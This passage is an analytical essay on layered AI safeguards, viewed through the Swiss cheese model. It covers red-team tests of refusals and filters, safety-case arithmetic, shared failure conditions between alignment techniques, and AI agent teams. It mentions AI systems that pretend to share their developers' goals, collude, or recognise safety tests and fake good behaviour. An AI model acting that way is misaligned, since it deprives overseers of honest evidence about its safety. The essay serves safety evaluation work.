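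| *International AI Safety Report 2025* | A safeguard at some stage, from training to monitoring after release | A flaw in the safeguard | Risks in general | Not defined |
| *From Alignment to Access Control* | A component of an application | The component's "security gap" | Not defined | A breach of policy |
| Dung and Mai | A technique for making AI systems behave as intended | A condition in which the technique may well fail | An attack, or another condition that defeats techniques | An AI catastrophe |

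The writers agree more about slices and holes than Perneger's respondents did, but most don't say what the arrow represents. On the pump ward it is the morphine, which can't search for holes, whereas a person who wants to misuse an AI assistant can try another request when one fails. Holes that rarely line up for an ordinary request may line up quite often for someone looking for them.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, counts the Swiss cheese model among older ideas "in which failure is assumed to be random". That is unfair to Reason, who thought that holes have causes such as budgets and staffing. But the criticism does apply to anyone who tests safeguards on random requests and expects the results to hold against someone determined to get past them.

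The 2023 version also mixes different kinds of things. According to its caption, the diagram shows how "technical factors" can improve safety, but the first layer listed is safety culture, which the same chapter calls a human factor. A company can measure how much unusual behaviour its anomaly detector misses, but it can't do the same for its safety culture. Under the British fuel depots' rules, neither safety culture nor red teaming, which is a way to find holes in other layers, would count as a layer. Information security mainly protects against theft, so it belongs in a different row of slices from the safeguards against misuse by customers. Of the five layers, only anomaly detection clearly stands between a customer's harmful request and the harm.

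Other people have fewer layers than they think. *From Alignment to Access Control* reports that some practitioners confuse Swiss cheese with a doughnut. They instruct an AI system to follow a policy and mistake this for defence in depth. The instructions may make the hole smaller, but the system is still a single layer.

### A claim precise enough to fail

"Several imperfect safeguards together make misuse unlikely" is hard to test because it does not name the misuse, the safeguards or a number. Suppose a company worries that its assistant will help people write emails that pose as a bank's. It has two layers. The assistant's training has taught it to refuse such requests, and a filter, which is a separate AI program, reads each answer before the customer sees it. The company could make its claim like this:

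| Part of the claim | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A usable email that poses as a bank's |
| Actor | Someone with no experience of fraud and an ordinary account |
| Layers | The assistant's refusal and the filter, in named versions |
| Miss rates | The assistant answers 10% of 5,000 requests written by paid testers, and the filter misses 5% of the same set |
| Dependence | None assumed either way, because testers run both layers on the same requests and count joint failures |
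| Joint claim | At most 1% of such requests get past both layers |
| Withdrawn if | More than 65 of 5,000 new requests get through, or the company changes a layer without repeating the test |

If the true rate were 1%, about 50 of the 5,000 new requests would get through, and chance would produce more than 65 only about one time in fifty. To support the claim, the company should want 38 or fewer to get through, which would make it about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. A result between 39 and 65 would be inconclusive, and the company should test more requests.

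The row on dependence matters most. If the layers failed independently, about 25 of the 5,000 requests would get past both (10% × 5% = 0.5%). Suppose the testers find this instead:

| | Filter catches it | Filter misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant refuses | 4,400 | 100 | 4,500 |
| Assistant answers | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Total | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |

(To fill in the top row, the testers need the answers of a version without the training to refuse. Otherwise the filter would have nothing to read.)

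The miss rates are exactly what the company stated, but 150 requests got past both layers, six times as many as we would expect if the layers failed independently. The filter misses 5% of all requests, but 30% of those the assistant answered. This is the pattern to expect if requests that look innocent to the assistant also tend to look innocent to the filter. The company would have to withdraw its claim.

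Even a true claim of this kind would not account for repeated attempts. If 1% of requests get through, and each attempt has the same chance, a person who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The company also needs to know how much effort people will make and how much harm one success does.

### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

A safety case is meant to deal with all of this in one document. The Google DeepMind paper defines it, following the British Ministry of Defence, as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. It distinguishes cases that rely on the AI system's inability to do serious harm from cases that rely on safeguards.

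Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote a safety case of the second kind for an imaginary company in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They follow the UK AI Security Institute's guidance on evaluating safeguards, and several of them work there. The misuser they model is a "novice" with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that the assistant does not add more than a stated amount of expected harm.

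The imaginary company has trained its assistant to refuse harmful requests, and it checks customers' identities. Filters scan both the requests and the answers. The company bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report weaknesses, and updates its defences every 24 hours.

The company first hires experts to write a set of harmful requests that covers the likely routes to harm. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). For each member of the red team, the company plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent.

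This design avoids the worst problem with the multiplication. The red team faces most of the safeguards at once, so any shared weakness shows up in the results, and nobody has to assume that the filters and the refusals fail independently. Account bans are the exception, because they would interrupt the red team too often. Instead, the company tells red team members when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, estimating the amount from another team's attempts to get round the identity checks.

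Clymer and colleagues then put the measured time into what they call an uplift model. In simplified form, the expected harm in a year is

attempts a year × average chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success

The company works out the harm with and without the assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds. The chance of success depends on how long people keep trying, and safeguards reduce it by using up their time.

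Suppose ten novices a year make an attempt, and each gives up after 20 weeks. Without the assistant, each week of work adds 0.2 percentage points to a novice's chance of success. With an assistant that has no safeguards, each week adds 1 percentage point. The red team finds that a novice has to spend three weeks getting round the safeguards for every week of useful help, so a novice gets five weeks of help in 20 weeks.

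| | Chance of success after 20 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 4% | 0.4 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20% | 2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 5% | 0.5 |

The assistant adds 0.1 successes a year with safeguards and 1.6 without them. But if novices are better than the red team at getting around the safeguards, and lose only one week for every week of help, their chance of success reaches 10% and the assistant adds 0.6 successes a year even with safeguards. An error of that size in one measurement makes the added harm six times as large.

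Several other inputs are estimated by experts rather than measured: how many people make an attempt, how long they persist, how much damage a success does and how likely success is without the assistant. If 100 people a year make an attempt instead of ten, the added harm is ten times as large, and red teaming would not show it. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative", which means that the company can choose values that overstate the risk. Their evidence that the company has done so is "expert assessment".

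One of these judgments, which is easy to miss, concerns how often the company patches weaknesses. In the tests, it does so after every three requests that the red team fulfils, rather than only once a day as in real use, so the tested safeguards are stronger in one respect. Clymer and colleagues call the change conservative because experts think a novice gains nothing from fulfilling more than three requests a day. If the experts are wrong, the tests make the assistant look safer than it is.

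The safety case does include a result that would change the company's mind. The red team keeps working after the release, and the company must improve its safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In an example simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit after somebody finds a way past all the safeguards, so a month is fast enough. A month would be too slow for harm that takes a few days or needs only a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for such threats.

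This argument is much easier to check than a diagram. A critic can dispute the number of attempts, hire a better red team or look for a route to harm that the experts left out. But the company is imaginary, so Clymer and colleagues have shown what a testable argument would look like without showing that any real assistant would pass.

### How confident can anyone be in such an argument?

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to attach a probability to such an argument. They used part of another published example, which argues that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. This part claims that if attackers used the system for a new type of attack, people would detect the attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven smaller judgments all being right.

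For illustration, they gave the three main pieces of evidence probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. When they multiplied these by their confidence in the reasoning that linked the evidence to the claim, they got about 20%. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in judgments about the future, and the fragment was only a small piece of the whole case. By the same arithmetic, an argument with 50 necessary parts would need about 99.9% confidence in each.

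A second filter therefore usually lowers the risk by giving an attack one more obstacle, but a second necessary claim lowers confidence in the argument because that claim could also be wrong. A company that spells out its assumptions will seem less sure than one that only asserts that its safeguards work, even though the second company relies on the same assumptions without writing them down.

Independence matters less for the more cautious method that Barrett and colleagues also used, which adds the doubts instead of multiplying the confidences. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. They list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but the addition doesn't require it, because the chance that at least one part is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

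The harder problem is where the probabilities come from. Human experts may give different numbers each time, so Barrett and colleagues used AI language models to simulate the experts in a structured series of estimates. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but it doesn't make the estimates correct, because they can agree with one another and still be wrong.

Barrett and colleagues still found the exercise useful because it showed which doubts mattered most and should be investigated first. They report that the developers of the method they used also think reliable absolute probabilities may often be impossible to obtain. A reader of a safety case should probably trust the ranking of its weak points more than the final percentage.

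### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Dung and Mai asked this about the techniques that developers use, or might later use, to make AI systems behave as intended. As with the reactor's layers, several techniques together protect much less if they all fail under the same conditions.

They compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. The techniques included:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI system's answers and training makes highly rated answers more common.
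- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another AI system does the rating according to written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system.
- Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering, in which developers find and adjust the patterns inside an AI system that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

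The conditions included sudden jumps in ability, AI systems that pretend to share their developers' goals, and collusion between AI systems. Some pairs of techniques shared many more weaknesses than others:

| Pair of techniques | Conditions that can defeat both, out of seven |
|---|---|
| AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation | 6 |
| Human feedback and AI feedback | 5 |
| Human feedback and debate | 4 |
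| Debate and representation engineering | 1 |

The cheap techniques that fit easily into current training have nearly the same weaknesses, so a company that uses all of them may have little more than one slice of defence. Dung and Mai suggest more work on combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. But both are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, in which a system behaves well in training and badly in new situations. Six of the seven techniques share this weakness.

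One of their seven conditions looks like a latent condition in Reason's sense. A technique may work but cost so much that companies decide not to use it. Testing the technique itself would not reveal this problem, because it comes from a budget decision.

The counts come from reasoning rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their summary table marks a technique called iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but their text describes it as prone to both. Two readers who coded the techniques separately would probably disagree about other entries too.

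Layers can also share a weakness without failing together. The second nurse and the hourly round are both less reliable on short-staffed nights, but they may fail on different nights. A list of shared conditions is a good guide to where joint failures are likely, but measuring how often they happen requires running the same inputs through every layer.

*Parallax* (2026) shows how easily a test can miss this. Three AI systems refused every harmful request in the tests, with or without extra written safety instructions, so the results could not show whether the instructions would help if the refusals failed. *Parallax* concludes that they would not, because anything that corrupts the system's reasoning also corrupts its reading of the instructions. By contrast, a separate program that checks the system's actions still blocked 98.9% of the attacks tested when the researchers assumed that the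 AI system had already failed.

A good way to measure dependence between layers is to assume that one has failed and test the next, as engineers could do with the reactor's valve and alarm. This works only if the assumed failure resembles the real one. Designers can also reduce dependence from the start. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that predict their surroundings, recommends layers that rely on partly independent observations, AI models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor does not defeat them all.

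### An experiment on a latent condition

On the pump ward, one latent condition might be that nobody feels responsible for the whole process. The nurse sets the rate, her colleague signs, and each assumes somebody else would notice a serious problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It is hard to test in hospitals because managers can't assign it to wards at random. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested it in teams of AI agents.

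In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers scored the program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between them.

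Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They tested five Anthropic models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times. The teams were usually less safe. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point.

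The researchers then changed how the teams worked. In some runs, one programmer became the safety lead, with the authority to fix any part of the system. In others, the manager wrote a document that stated the safety requirements for everyone. A second task was to build a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. These are the average gains in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points:

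| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

On the sepsis task, naming a safety lead brought the team back to the single agent's level on average. On the news task, naming a lead did almost nothing alone, but the lead and the document together closed about two thirds of the gap between the team and the single agent. Neither having agents review one another's work nor telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility reliably helped in either task.

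To find out why, the researchers had another AI system read the record of each run and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Among runs that matched on these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage in safety score shrank from 24 points to 4 in the sepsis task. In the news task it shrank only from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of that gap.

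The system that read the records had information about how each run ended, as investigators do after an accident. Srinivasan and colleagues instructed it not to reason backwards from the outcome and to support every finding with a quotation. That should limit hindsight, but it can't stop the system from searching harder in runs where patients died. They also note that they assigned the arrangements at random, but not the agents' behaviour. The effect of naming a lead is therefore causal, but the explanation in terms of responsibility is an inference.

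This is still better evidence about latent conditions than most accident investigations can provide. The researchers named the condition, removed it in some runs and not others, and counted the results. The analysis of the sepsis task covered 1,054 runs, and no patient was at risk. The experiment could have shown that the safety lead made no difference, and the results for the news program came close to showing that.

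The result applies to these AI teams, though, not to a ward's staff. It doesn't even transfer easily between tasks. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news task. Reason wanted indicators that would work across many kinds of system, but this one varied greatly between two programming tasks done by the same AI agents.

### Holes nobody listed

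Every method so far begins with a list of hazards, layers or conditions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a system the company trained to work on long tasks. During limited use by employees, the system failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access.

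OpenAI's list of holes had therefore been incomplete. An entry for "unexpected behaviour on long tasks" would have covered these failures, but it would also have covered almost any other failure and would not have helped anyone decide what to test. A latent condition that an investigator can find in any organisation has the same fault.

In their example, Barrett and colleagues relied on monitoring to catch new types of attack, because nobody can test an AI system for an attack that nobody has thought of. For the same reason, they could not estimate how often the monitoring would miss one. They suggest that developers may need to rely more on resilience, the ability to limit the damage and recover.

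A safeguard can still help against a hole that nobody has listed. OpenAI found the failures during limited internal use, before it gave more people access, and it could stop the system. A pause button can work even if nobody predicted the failure, as long as somebody notices that something has gone wrong. The new tests also make the discovery more useful than a finding in an accident report, because OpenAI can run them on its next system to see whether that system fails in the same way.

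### Many trials on a changing system

AI safeguards are easier to check because testers can run many trials. The 30,000 trials that would take the reactor's engineers years need only a modest amount of computing for a filter that reads text. Testers can also switch off one layer and repeat exactly the same requests, whereas a hospital cannot remove a nurse and repeat exactly the same cases. Agreement between analysts matters less when they can rerun the test, which the thirty people who studied the Uber crash could not do.

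Even a large number of tests is weak evidence if the tests are unlike real use. Thirty thousand polite requests would have the same flaw as the engineers' mild weekday mornings. Attackers also adapt to safeguards and share what they learn, so a miss rate that was accurate in March may be too low by June. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep their red team working after release and let it use what other people have discovered.

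The safeguards change as well. A reactor's valve stays the same for years, but companies often replace their AI models and update their filters. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis results, the same team structure reduced safety by about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and 35 points with Opus 4.6, so a test of one model could not have shown that the other was safe. Thirty thousand successful trials therefore support a claim about only one version, and the company has to repeat at least some of them after each change.

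An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. According to Fattahi's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some systems are learning to tell safety tests from real use. That would weaken the evidence even if the requests were perfectly realistic, just as a test of nurses would be weaker if they could recognise the practice pumps.

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on AI systems not faking good behaviour during safety testing. In 2025 they gave two reasons for discounting this possibility. The first, that AI systems could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass, is weaker now than it was then. The second was that a system would need a motive to help novices cause harm, which seemed unlikely. This still has some force for misuse, where the danger comes from the customer, but it would not help show that the AI system itself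 is trustworthy, because there the system's own motives are in question.

More testing could overturn most of the current evidence for layered safeguards. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes their assurances as "primarily empirical" and notes that few guardrails can guarantee safety. That is not a reason to dismiss them, since the second nurse's check has no guarantee either. But a company should state its claim with a version number, a date and a description of the people who tried to break the safeguards, and should expect to withdraw the claim from time to time.
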